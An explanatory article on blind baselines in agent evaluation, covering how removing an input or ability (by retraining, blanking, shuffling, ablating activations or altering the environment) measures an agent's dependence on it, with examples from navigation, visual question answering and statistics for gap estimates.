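# Blind baselines in agent evaluation: removing an ability to measure how much a learned agent depends on it

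## What is a blind baseline, and what does it control for?

A blind baseline is a control agent that lacks one ability but otherwise matches the agent under study (the full agent) as closely as possible. The missing ability can be sight, but it can also be reading instructions, recognizing a partner, or recognizing that a test is under way. Researchers run both agents on the same test and subtract the blind baseline's score from the full agent's. The difference, called the gap, is their estimate of how much the ability contributes.

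The method matters most for learned agents, because they have no hand-written rules that would show which inputs they depend on.

### Agents, policies and scores

An agent is a program that repeatedly receives an observation and picks an action until the task ends. An observation may combine several modalities, or kinds of input, such as camera images, written instructions and a position reading. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In a learned agent, the policy is usually a neural network, and training sets its weights.

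*Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simulator for virtual robots, and its navigation task is a convenient example. The agent is a cylinder 1.5 metres tall and 0.2 metres across. It starts at a random spot in a 3D scan of a real building and must reach a point whose coordinates it is given. It can turn left or right by 10 degrees, move forward 0.25 metres, or stop. Every version of the agent has an idealised GPS and compass. Some versions also have a colour camera, a depth sensor (which measures the distance to whatever is in front), or both. An attempt, or episode, succeeds only if the agent issues the stop action within 0.2 metres of the goal and within its limit of 500 actions. The success rate is the share of episodes that succeed. Success weighted by path length (SPL) also penalises detours. A successful episode scores l / max(p, l), where l is the length of the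 shortest path and p is the length of the agent's path, and a failed episode scores zero.

Savva and colleagues trained their agents with reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's weights to favor actions that bring more reward over the episode. After each action, the agent receives a reward of d(t−1) − d(t) − 0.01, where d(t) is the remaining distance to the goal at step t. It receives a bonus of 10 on arrival.

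The other common method is imitation, in which the network learns to reproduce a demonstrator's actions. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) compared two variants of this method for navigation agents. Under teacher forcing, the agent follows the demonstrated route whatever action it predicts, so it sees only that route. Under student forcing, the agent acts on its own predictions, and training compares each prediction with the step that would have put the agent on the shortest path.

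Neither method specifies which input the policy should use. A policy that reaches the goal using GPS readings alone earns the same reward as one that uses vision.

### A robot with its camera covered

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a loading dock to a reception desk. It delivers 95 out of 100, and its makers credit its front camera. An engineer then tapes over the lens and repeats the hundred deliveries, and 93 parcels arrive. The robot had been navigating by wheel rotations and contact with the wall, which worked because the building never changed. The first run accurately measured how often the robot delivered parcels, but the second run was needed to show how little that success depended on sight.

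Embodied question answering is the task of moving through a building and then answering questions about it. *Answering Without Arriving* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, on this task in simulated houses. The model had to find an object and then answer multiple-choice questions about things along the correct route. In 200 episodes it never reached the object. It travelled about a metre on average and usually got stuck, yet it answered 45.5% of the 800 questions correctly. The same model scored 45.4% when given no images, only the question, the answer options and the name of the target room.

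That near-zero gap is an average that hides large differences between types of question. On questions about whether an object had dropped out of view, the agent with images scored 61.8% and the blind agent scored 36.3%. On questions about whether something existed, the agent with images scored 40.7% and the blind agent scored 57.5%. So the images probably did change the answers, raising accuracy on some types of question and lowering it on others.

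### What the other controls rule out

A good score has several possible explanations besides the ability of interest, and a different control tests each of them.

| Control | How it works | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | Picks its actions or answers by chance | The score is luck |
| Majority-answer baseline | Always gives the commonest answer in the training data | The answers are lopsided |
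| Blind baseline | Works from everything except the one ability | The remaining inputs are enough |
| Oracle agent | Receives the correct output of the ability | Something other than the ability holds the score down |

For agents that act, the equivalent of always giving the majority answer is always taking the same action. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) used vision-language models as drivers on a simulated highway. For each available action, they also ran a control policy that always chose it. The policy that always chose "slow" covered 514 metres on average and crashed in 3.1% of episodes, while a random policy covered 339 metres and crashed in 78.1%. Any model that mostly chooses "slow" will therefore look competent compared with the random policy. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models tested, chose "slow" in 308 of 310 decisions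 and crashed in one of twelve episodes.

The oracle agent provides an upper reference point. Garg and colleagues had the simulator follow the correct route and gave their model the images that went with each question. The model's accuracy rose to 57.4%, which suggests that the route held useful evidence the agent had failed to gather, but also that better navigation alone would still leave many questions answered wrongly. *E3VS-Bench* (2026), a test whose questions depend on the viewpoint, has a fuller set of reference points: models given only text, models given the view from the starting position, and, at the top, models given a view from which human annotators judged the question answerable.

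Oracles need checking too. The scripted controller that de Curtò and colleagues label an oracle had the true positions of the other cars, but it crashed in 37.5% of episodes and covered less ground than the policy that always chose "slow". In the embodied test, 116 questions are about how many rooms the route passed through. For 69 of them, the number of images in the oracle's input equalled the right answer, so a program that only counted images would have scored 59.5% on these questions.

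The random agent is by far the most common of these controls and the easiest to beat. In one of the two sets of buildings that Savva and colleagues used, it succeeded in 3% of episodes, even with a rule that stopped it automatically whenever it came within 0.2 metres of the goal. A retrained blind agent, which was trained from the start with no camera or depth sensor, succeeded in 62%. The agent with a colour camera succeeded in 64%, which is 61 points above the random agent but only 2 points above the blind agent. The agent with a depth sensor succeeded in 89%, which is 27 points above the blind agent.

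The random agent never trains, so it cannot learn any regularities in the test. The gap between its score and the full agent's therefore combines the effects of the camera, the GPS, the training and any regularities in the buildings and routes. Those regularities can be simple. In the navigation data that Thomason and colleagues examined, an agent could memorise that a left turn hardly ever follows a right turn, or that a route goes forward for a typical number of steps. They argue that a baseline should capture such regularities, because otherwise beating it does not indicate that an agent is solving the task.

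### Origin in partial-input baselines

Blind baselines for agents come from a simpler method in question answering, where researchers train a model on only part of each example and measure how well it performs. Such a model is called a partial-input baseline.

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, applied a blind baseline to visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a photograph. The question writers for the standard dataset could see the photograph, and they asked whether there was a clock tower only when there was one. As a result, answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87% on those questions. Over the whole dataset, always giving the most common answer scored 27.4%, and a model that read the question without seeing the image scored 48.2%. A full model of similar design scored 54.4%, so access to the image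 added about 6 points. The best full model scored 60.4%, but its 12-point lead over the blind model also reflects a different design and stronger image features.

A little probability shows why the majority answer is too low a bar. Write a for the answer, q for the question and v for the image. The best that a predictor can do is:

- with one fixed answer, max_a P(a);
- with the question, Σ_q P(q) · max_a P(a | q);
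- with the question and the image, Σ_{q,v} P(q, v) · max_a P(a | q, v).

These quantities never decrease down the list, because an ideal predictor can ignore extra input. Only the increase from question to question-plus-image can be attributed to sight. (Trained networks are not ideal predictors, and Thomason and colleagues found navigation agents that did better with an input missing.) The formulas also explain why Goyal and colleagues collected, for most questions, a second, similar photograph with a different answer. Balancing P(a) over the dataset would have left P(a | q) as skewed as before, with "yes" right for 98% of questions that began "Is there a clock". With paired photographs, a question-only model must get at least one of each pair wrong, and question-only accuracy fell from 48.2% to 41.4%.

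*Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018) calls the question-only model "blind", in quotation marks, and describes it as a standard baseline for new datasets.

A parallel finding for text was published the same year. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. On the widely used SNLI dataset, it scored 67.0%, while always guessing the most common label would score 34.3%. The classifier could exploit patterns in how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. To contradict a premise, they often added a word like "not" or "nobody", and to write something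 that followed from it, they often replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dogs" with "animals". One leading model that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the test examples the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets. It beat the majority answer on six and did no better on the other four. The six results led the researchers to doubt that the majority answer was a good measure of a dataset's difficulty.

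A shortcut is a regularity that yields right answers without the intended ability. *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey by Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), connects exploiting shortcuts with Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The survey also counts a model as a partial baseline if it receives the whole input but lacks a capability. For example, the model may be able to process only one document at a time, while the questions supposedly require combining several.

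*Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2018) tested baselines that ignored the building on the first embodied question-answering dataset. One baseline, little more than a lookup table, found the same or nearest question in the training data and gave its most frequent answer. It scored 48.45%, compared with 17.15% for the majority answer. The best published agent scored 53.6% when it started ten steps from the object and 44.3% when it started fifty steps away. All but 6 of the 933 test questions also occurred in the training data, which largely explains the result. *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) responded that the blindfolded model answered well but navigated no better than chance, while the agents it outscored navigated much better. These findings are compatible because the task requires both navigating and answering, and answer accuracy measures only the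 answering.

### The recipe, and the problem of matching

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set the procedure out in four steps:

1. Decide which part of the input to use.
2. Cut every example in the training set and the test set down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Test it on the reduced test set.

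A high score from a blind baseline means that unintended patterns can solve at least that much of the dataset, but a low score doesn't rule out shortcuts, because some appear only when all parts of the input are present.

Thomason and colleagues wrote the full agent as a(t) ← M(V(t), L, a(t−1); W). The model M picks the next action a(t) from the current image V(t), the written instruction L, the previous action a(t−1), and W, a list of the physically possible moves. Their blind version is M(0, L, a(t−1); W), which replaces the image with zeros. The network keeps the same architecture and number of parameters, so only the input differs.

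It is not always easy to make a blind baseline match the full agent in everything except the removed ability. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), which tests planning from video, removed the videos for its no-vision control, along with the still frames and the metadata derived from them. The paper notes that the comparison therefore measures the effect of removing all three, not the pixels alone. It also reports scores for a text-only model, Qwen3-8B, but warns that this is a different network from the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B with its images removed.

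### Three questions about one camera

The engineer with the tape might mean three different things when she asks whether the delivery robot needs its camera.

A blind baseline can also test whether a task is possible without vision. If a single robot delivers parcels without a camera, the deliveries don't require one. A failure is much weaker evidence that they do, since some other blind robot might have succeeded. *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (2026) reports that models for household tasks completed almost nothing when black images replaced their camera views, and concludes that its benchmark requires vision. One model, Embodied-R1.5, completed 5.5% of tasks in one simulator and 2.7% in another. The drop is good evidence that text alone was not enough for these models. It is weaker evidence about a model trained without vision, which would have had the chance to learn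 other ways to do the tasks.

Taping over the lens is the right experiment for measuring how much a trained robot, as it is now, depends on its camera. It produces a disabled agent, which is the same trained policy with the ability removed and no chance to relearn. An agent can depend on an input without using it well. In one experiment, de Curtò and colleagues had a vision-language model give high-level commands to a rover. The rover reached 8 of 25 goals with real images and none with blank ones, when the model commanded "stop" at every step. The images clearly affected the model's behaviour, but random commands reached 14 goals.

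Finally, she may be deciding whether to fit cameras to the next batch, in which case she should consider how a robot might adapt to having no camera. Taping over the camera can mislead her here, because a policy trained with images may stop dead without them, while one trained without a camera may learn to follow the walls and deliver nearly as much. She needs to compare the full agent with a retrained blind agent, and the result can depend on the measure. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), agents trained with only a sense of their own movement reached their goals surprisingly often but took longer paths, with an SPL (success weighted by path length) of 62.9 against 83.0 for a sighted agent.

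The retrained control also helps avoid crediting an input with gains that came from training in general. *SeePhys Pro* (2026) describes models trained with reinforcement learning on physics problems that were chosen because they require images, but with the images removed. The models' scores on other mathematics and physics tests still rose because of cues left in the text.

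## How is an ability removed, and what does each way of removing it measure?

Researchers can remove an ability from an agent in five main ways. They can train a new agent that never has the input. They can keep the trained agent and, at test time, replace the input with something uninformative, such as a black image, or with the input from a different episode. They can overwrite the part of the network that represents the information, or they can change the environment so that there is nothing to perceive. Two methods can give performance gaps that differ by tens of points for the same agent and ability.

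### The two gaps

Much of that disagreement depends on whether the blind baseline had a chance to relearn. Write S for the average score over a set of test episodes. Then:

- retrained gap = S(full agent) − S(retrained blind agent)
- disabled gap = S(full agent) − S(full agent with the input removed)

The retrained gap compares two networks that trained separately. The disabled gap compares one network with itself.

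In an invented example, a delivery robot completes 80% of its deliveries with its camera and 20% with tape over the lens. An identical network trained from the start without a camera completes 70%. The retrained gap is 80 − 70 = 10 points, and the disabled gap is 80 − 20 = 60 points. The first robot's policy relies heavily on the camera, but a network trained without one does nearly as well. Reporting only the retrained gap would hide how badly this robot would do with a broken camera, while reporting only the disabled gap would make cameras look far more necessary for deliveries than they are.

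The two gaps differ by 50 points, the retrained blind agent's score minus the disabled agent's score. This difference has at least two sources. The retrained agent may have learned another way to deliver parcels. It was also trained without camera images, so their absence doesn't disrupt it, while the disabled agent, with its camera taped over, receives black images unlike anything in its training. We can't tell from the three scores alone how much each source contributes.

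The retrained gap can also be the larger of the two. Suppose the camera helps a robot learn the layout of the building during training, and the robot then steers mostly by wheel rotations. Taping over the lens might lower its score by only 2 points, while a robot trained without a camera might never learn the layout and score 20 points lower.

*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) measured the effect of removing an input with and without retraining, in a setting where the right answer was known. Simulated players chose repeatedly among four options with drifting payoffs, and models learned to predict each player's next choice from earlier choices and rewards. The score was the negative log likelihood, which is lower for better predictions and is 1.386 for uniform guessing. In one condition, the players chose by the rewards they had received, apart from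 some random choices. A fine-tuned Llama language model scored 0.392 with the rewards, and a second version trained without them scored 0.475. The first version scored 0.586 when given another player's rewards. Removing the rewards therefore worsened the score by 0.083 with retraining and 0.194 without it.

Both losses are small, even though rewards drove the players' choices and the rule that generated those choices lost 2.067 under the same swap. A model can make little use of the rewards because earlier choices can predict later ones well. Xie also warns against treating the two losses as parts of one total. Each describes a fitted model under a particular operation and does not estimate how much the players relied on rewards.

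### Training a new agent without the input

Retraining can keep the architecture and the number of parameters the same, as Thomason and colleagues did by replacing images with zeros. The training budget is harder to match. Even with the same number of training steps, a blind agent may learn more slowly and still be improving when training stops. If researchers tune settings such as the learning rate for the full agent and reuse them for the blind one, the performance gap includes the benefit of tuning. In reinforcement learning, the training data will also differ, because each agent learns from the places it visits, and a blind agent visits different ones.

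Even the sign of the gap can depend on the training procedure. On routes through unfamiliar buildings, Thomason and colleagues found a retrained gap for vision of −2.5 points with teacher forcing, where the agent follows the demonstrated route, and +7.9 points with student forcing, where it acts on its own predictions. So a retrained gap measures how much an input adds for a given architecture and training procedure, not how much the full agent relies on it.

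Few researchers can afford to repeat the original training of a large pretrained model, so they may instead fine-tune an existing model without images. That model may keep what it learned from images in its earlier training. If a company offers a model only through an online interface, outsiders may not be able to retrain it at all.

### Replacing the input with a blank or an average

Replacing the input at test time leaves the agent unchanged, including its weights, and takes only a test run. But the replacement both removes information and gives the network an input that may be unlike anything in its training. Training shapes a network's outputs for the kinds of input in the training data, so its output for a completely black image could be almost anything. A disabled agent may therefore fail even when its other inputs would have been enough to finish the task.

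Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and reached 76.68% accuracy. They then replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour. The accuracy of a classifier trained on normal images fell to 0.5%, while new classifiers trained on the altered images reached 63.53%. The disabled gap was about 76 points and the retrained gap about 13. The altered images still held enough information for 63.53% accuracy, so missing information can't explain most of the drop.

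Hooker and colleagues argue that a replacement value counts as uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. Their response was a procedure called remove and retrain, which they used to judge methods that rank pixels by importance:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under study.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
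3. Train new networks from random starting weights on the altered training images, five times for each condition.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The better the ranking, the more sharply accuracy should fall.

A test of the idea used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as features were removed, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all the useless features, 75% of the total, had been removed.

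After retraining, the network that takes the final test is no longer the one whose behaviour the researchers wanted to explain. If two features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in the procedure's scores related to blurriness. That criticism matters less for a blind baseline, which removes a whole input without ranking pixels.

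An unfamiliar input can also push a model towards one particular answer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, its answer changed to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. They measure this effect, which they call missingness bias, by comparing how often the model gives each answer:

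bias = D_KL(answer frequencies on masked inputs ‖ answer frequencies on the originals)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of frequencies are identical and grows as they move apart.

The same comparison is useful for agents. The rover that de Curtò and colleagues tested stood still when it was given blank images. It may have lacked information about where to go, or blank images may happen to trigger "stop". The rover reaches zero goals in either case. A table of how often an agent chooses each action, with and without the input, at least shows that the agent has frozen.

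Sridhar and colleagues sort the existing remedies into more realistic replacements, retraining on masked inputs, and architectures that can ignore missing parts. They propose a less demanding remedy, which leaves the model as it is and trains a small correction to its output scores. The correction turns the scores z into Wz + b, so that the model's answers on masked inputs match its answers on the originals. On medical data, this often did as well as the more demanding remedies. However, fitting the correction is itself a small amount of training on masked inputs, so a corrected agent is no longer purely disabled, and any report of its gap should say so.

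A more realistic replacement works well when only part of an image has to go. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) examines models that estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat, using ultrasound video. A black patch in an ultrasound image is a visible feature that a model might respond to. The study therefore fills the region of interest with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan. It then does the same to a control region of equal area and subtracts the effect:

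u = |E(region replaced) − E(original)| − |E(control replaced) − E(original)|

Here E is the model's estimate. The subtraction removes any effect of altering the image that doesn't depend on which part is altered. A robotics researcher could do the same by covering the object a robot must grasp in one test and an equally large patch of wall in another. Removing the whole image allows no such control, because no other region of equal size is left to cover.

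### Shuffling the input between episodes

Shuffling avoids blank inputs altogether. The agent receives a real image, but one that belongs to a different example. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, built a measure on this idea for models that take several modalities. For a model f that answers questions about images, the score with images removed is the average, over examples i and randomly chosen examples j, of

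1[f(question_i, image_j) = answer_i]

The bracket equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weights and the overall collection of images stay the same, and there is no replacement value to choose.

Shuffling the images, however, creates unnatural pairings. A question about a giraffe may come with a photograph of a kitchen, which can mislead the model as well as deprive it of the right evidence. In tests by Gat and colleagues, the model LXMERT scored 52.73% on counting questions with the right images and 14.55% with shuffled ones. A model could have scored 19.01% by ignoring the images and always giving the most common answer, so the wrong images probably lowered LXMERT's score beyond the effect of losing the right ones.

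*SHAPE* (2022) also points out that an image taken from another example can support the correct answer if both examples share that answer, but works against it if they don't. The two effects can cancel in the average, so the paper measures them separately.

Shuffling an input, like any test without retraining, measures how one particular model uses that input. Gat and colleagues tested a model that judges whether an answer fits a question about a video of a social situation. It scored 67.38%, and shuffling the videos lowered its score by 2.96 points. They then trained a new classifier on the answers alone, and it scored 68.65%. Correct answers in the dataset tended to sound positive and wrong ones negative. The original model made some use of the videos, but a model could score at least as well without them.

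Another problem arises with agents that move, because their images depend on their actions. If a robot receives the camera recording from another episode, the view no longer shifts when the robot turns. Shuffling single frames is worse, because the view then jumps at every step. Xie avoided the jumps by giving each player the complete reward sequence of one other player, in its original order. But the models in that study only predicted the next choice in a recorded history. When an agent acts, even a complete recording from another episode doesn't match its actions, and the disabled gap includes the effect of that mismatch.

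### Suppressing an internal representation

Some abilities have no separate input to remove. A model that recognises a test does so from the same text that contains the task, so deleting the text would also delete the task. Researchers can instead look for units in the network, or combinations of units, that carry the information, and overwrite their activations (the numbers the units produce as the network runs). Steering a model against evaluation awareness works similarly.

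Disabling units keeps the input and the weights the same, but it may change whatever else those units do, because one unit can carry several kinds of information. The information being removed may also survive elsewhere in the network. A small disabled gap might therefore mean that the ability hardly matters or that the intervention failed to remove it. Checking whether the model can still output the information, or whether a simple classifier can still recover it from the activations, helps to distinguish these two explanations.

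The choice of replacement value returns here, and it is the subject of much of the work from 2026. Zero looks like the natural choice, but as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, a unit has no particular reason to treat zero as neutral. The alternatives include:

- the unit's average activation over a set of inputs;
- its activation on some other input, known as resampling;
- random noise;
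- the constant that leaves the model with the smallest loss.

The last of these makes a disabled agent less likely to fail merely because the constant was poorly chosen.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) works out where each choice lands. Take a pair of inputs, one true and one false, on which a unit has activations a_T and a_F. Let m be their midpoint and Δ = a_F − a_T. When the true input is present, replacing the activation with a value v puts the unit at

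λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

On this scale, +1 is the unit's normal activation, −1 is its activation on the false input, and 0 is halfway between them. Suppose a_T = 6 and a_F = 4. Then m = 5 and Δ = −2, and setting the unit to zero gives λ = −5. This pushes the unit well past its usual value for "false" instead of removing the distinction between true and false. Zero or an average activation is neutral only if it equals the midpoint, and for an average, that depends on which inputs were averaged.

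The choice of replacement affects some results more than others. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), one test kept only the components that supposedly produce a prediction and replaced all the others. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were resampled activations. The figure for zeros was higher partly because zeroing also removed components that had been working against the prediction. On another measurement in the same paper, the results for zeros, averages and resampled values were within seven points of each other.

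*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed single components from GPT-2 small, an early language model, to find which others act as backups. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.603 when it replaced the removed component's values with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with averages.

Sometimes the choice of replacement value makes little difference. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), replacing weights in language models with their overall average gave almost the same result as replacing them with zero, because the average was tiny compared with the weights it replaced. The two methods may give different results for activations, whose averages can be far from zero.

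It is sensible to repeat the test with several replacement values, because a gap that appears with only one of them probably reflects that value more than the ability. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses activations from an alternative input in its main analysis, because zeros and averages can push a network into unfamiliar states. It then repeats the comparison with zeros and with averages.

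### Taking the cue out of the environment

The last method changes the environment instead of the agent. Suppose several agents play a trading game in which each player wears a different colour, and a researcher wants to know how much they gain from recognising past partners. She can make every player wear grey. This leaves the weights and the input format unchanged, and every image still shows a real scene from the game. Agents trained with colours and tested in grey are disabled agents, while agents both trained and tested in grey are retrained blind agents.

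Turning the players grey to hide their identities may also make them harder to see against the floor. And if all the agents lose the ability to recognise one another, each agent's score reflects its partners' changed behaviour as well as its own loss. Changing the colours only in the images that one agent receives avoids this second problem, as long as the other players still see the original colours.

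A blind baseline can help check whether removing colour from the game has side effects. An agent that never had access to colour should score the same in the colour and grey versions. If its score drops by 5 points in the grey version while the full agent's drops by 20, then 15 points is a better estimate of what the colours contributed, assuming the side effects hurt both agents equally.

### Differences, ratios and chance

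Once the scores are in, there are several ways to compare them. The difference is the simplest, but researchers often want to say what share of the full agent's performance a blind baseline can reproduce. This is where chance matters. Suppose a test has four answer options, the blind baseline scores 50% and the full agent scores 75%. The plain ratio is 50 / 75 = 0.67. But guessing alone would score 25%, so the ratio after subtracting chance is

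(50 − 25) / (75 − 25) = 0.5

After subtracting chance from both scores, the blind baseline reproduces half of the full agent's performance, compared with two thirds before the subtraction. The difference between the scores is 25 points in both cases, because chance cancels out. When some answers are much more common than others, the formula should use the score from always giving the most common answer instead of chance.

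Gat and colleagues divide the disabled gap in two ways. To compare tasks, they divide it by 100% minus the majority-answer score, which is the most that any model could gain over that baseline. To compare models on the same task, they divide it by the model's own full score. Their results for image shuffling show how much the choice matters:

| Model and questions | Full score | Images shuffled | Disabled gap | Gap ÷ (100 − majority) | Gap ÷ full score |
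|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, all | 68.97 | 36.46 | 32.51 | 47.4% | 47.2% |
| LMH, all | 54.33 | 27.90 | 26.43 | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| LXMERT, yes/no | 85.30 | 64.58 | 20.72 | 41.0% | 24.3% |
| LXMERT, open-ended | 60.86 | 16.81 | 44.05 | 45.6% | 72.4% |

By the plain difference in scores, LXMERT depends on images more than LMH does, but dividing that difference by each model's own score reverses the order. LXMERT's difference is less than half as large on yes/no questions as on open-ended ones, but most of that contrast disappears once the calculation accounts for how well always giving the most common answer would score on yes/no questions.

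Ratios are unreliable when the full agent scores close to chance. With chance at 25%, a full agent at 27% and a blind one at 26% give a corrected ratio of 0.5, although their scores differ by only one point. The ratio is meaningless when the full agent scores below chance, as the rover did. Its 8 goals with images and 0 without, against 14 for random commands, give (0 − 14) / (8 − 14) = 2.3. It is safest to report the raw scores, including the one for chance, and add a ratio only if the full agent clearly beats chance.

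### Ceilings and floors

A gap can also be small because the test is too easy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Let It Be Simple*, tested a robot-arm policy in simulation, with 500 attempts on each group of tasks. On a group that mainly required picking out the right object, removing the camera on the robot's wrist lowered the success rate by 3.2 points, from 99.6% to 96.4%. On a group of longer tasks, removing it lowered the rate by 32 points, from 85.2% to 53.2%.

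In the first result, removing the wrist camera raised failures from 2 in 500 to 18 in 500. This ninefold increase is easy to miss when both scores are near 100%, which can make the camera seem unimportant. Very hard tests also hide differences, because a full agent that almost always fails can't do much worse. The most informative tests are those where the full agent succeeds often but not always and the blind baseline has room to do better or worse.

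Chen and colleagues do not explicitly say whether they retrained the policy after removing each input. The drop from 85.2% to 53.2% might therefore mean either that this policy relies on its wrist camera or that a policy trained without one would also perform poorly.

### How certain is the gap?

Every score in a gap is an estimate from a limited number of episodes. Return to the invented robot, which completes 80% of its deliveries against 70% for the retrained blind agent, and suppose that each makes 100 separate deliveries. The standard error of the difference is

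√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.061

An approximate 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here runs from −2 to 22 points. The interval includes zero, so 100 deliveries in each condition are too few to rule out that the camera adds nothing. With 500 in each, the interval narrows to about 5 to 15 points.

Pairing the episodes can achieve much of this without extra runs. Both agents get the same starting points, destinations and obstacles, so a difficult delivery is difficult for both. Suppose that in 100 paired deliveries both agents succeed in 68, both fail in 18, only the full agent succeeds in 12, and only the blind agent succeeds in 2. The totals are still 80 and 70. If u is the number that only the full agent completes, w the number that only the blind agent completes, and n the number of pairs, the standard error is

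√(u + w − (u − w)² / n) / n = √(12 + 2 − 1) / 100 ≈ 0.036

The interval now runs from about 3 to 17 points and excludes zero. Separate intervals for the two agents (roughly 72% to 88% and 61% to 79%) would have been misleading, because a reader might conclude from their overlap that there is no real difference.

Starting both agents from the same state has limits, because they soon end up in different situations. Chen and colleagues also compared agents from the same point mid-episode. One version of their policy had no reading of the arm's own position, and it often failed to grasp objects. They saved snapshots of the simulation from just before the grasp in failed runs, then restarted both versions from those snapshots. The full policy succeeded in 94.4% of these attempts and the version without the reading in 5.6%. A grasp was therefore still possible from these positions, and the version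 without the reading failed because of what it did next.

Each of those percentages comes from 36 attempts, two from each of 18 snapshots. Attempts that share a snapshot are likely to have the same outcome, so the 36 attempts provide less information than 36 independent ones would. The same applies when an agent answers several questions in each episode. One solution is the bootstrap, which repeatedly samples whole episodes at random with replacement, recalculates the gap each time, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

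Even a narrow interval of this kind describes only the networks that took the test. Training starts from random weights, so a second run can produce a better or worse agent. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each condition, and the accuracy of 63.53% had a spread of only 0.13 points. Agents trained by reinforcement learning often vary much more. Suppose three full agents score 76, 80 and 84, and three retrained blind agents score 66, 70 and 74. The average gap is still 10 points, but with so few runs the 95% interval goes from about 1 to 19, even if each agent took the test an unlimited number of times.

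Many published intervals leave out variation between training runs. Xie states that the intervals in that study cover variation between players but not between training runs, and the Llama model had only one run. The standard deviations that Gat and colleagues report come from repeating the shuffle, so they reflect the random pairing of images but not how a newly trained model might differ. For a disabled gap, researchers can calculate the gap within each trained network and then average, which cancels much of the difference between good and bad runs. They can't do this for a retrained gap because the full and blind agents are trained separately, so it usually takes more training runs to reach the same precision.

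If the interval for the gap runs from −2 to 22 points, the ability may contribute nothing or a great deal, so the result can't support the claim that the agent does as well without it. To support that claim, researchers should decide beforehand how small a gap would be negligible, say 3 points, and then collect enough episodes and training runs for the whole interval to fall between −3 and 3.

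## How well do navigation agents do without sight or without instructions?

In vision-and-language navigation, an agent starts inside a building and follows written directions to a destination. Much of the early work used Room-to-Room, a benchmark set in real houses and offices. Each building is a network of about 117 viewpoints, each with a panoramic photograph, and the agent jumps between neighbouring viewpoints until it decides to stop. The directions, which people wrote for each route, mention both movements ("turn right") and things to see ("stop by the mirror"). An attempt succeeds if the agent stops within 3 metres of the goal.

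The task seems to need both sight and language. To check, Thomason and colleagues retrained a published Room-to-Room agent without images, then without instructions, then without either. The last version had only its own previous actions and a list of the moves physically open to it. They repeated the comparison with both teacher forcing and student forcing. These are the success rates in percent, in buildings from the training set (familiar) and in new ones (unfamiliar):

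| Agent | Teacher forcing, familiar | Teacher forcing, unfamiliar | Student forcing, familiar | Student forcing, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 27.1 | 19.6 | 38.6 | 21.8 |
| No vision | 23.0 | 22.1 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| No instructions | 21.2 | 16.6 | 30.6 | 13.3 |
| Action history only | 18.5 | 17.1 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Hand-written rule | 15.9 | 16.3 | 15.9 | 16.3 |

The hand-written rule picks a random direction and takes up to five steps forward, turning right when it can't go forward. With teacher forcing, the full agent beat this rule by only 3.3 points in unfamiliar buildings, and the agent without vision beat both.

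### Teacher forcing and student forcing

Suppose the demonstrated route is forward, forward, left, forward, stop, and the agent predicts "right" at the third step. Under teacher forcing, the prediction counts as an error, but the agent still turns left and receives "left" as its previous action at the next step. Its training therefore never includes what follows a mistake. At test time the agent follows its own predictions, so one wrong turn can lead to views unlike any it trained on.

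With student forcing, the agent does turn right, and the correct next action is the one that would put it back on the shortest path to the goal. The agent sees more of each building and practices recovering from errors, though it may need more training to learn the task. Thomason and colleagues suggest that the extra exploration and training helped the full agent connect what it saw with what it read.

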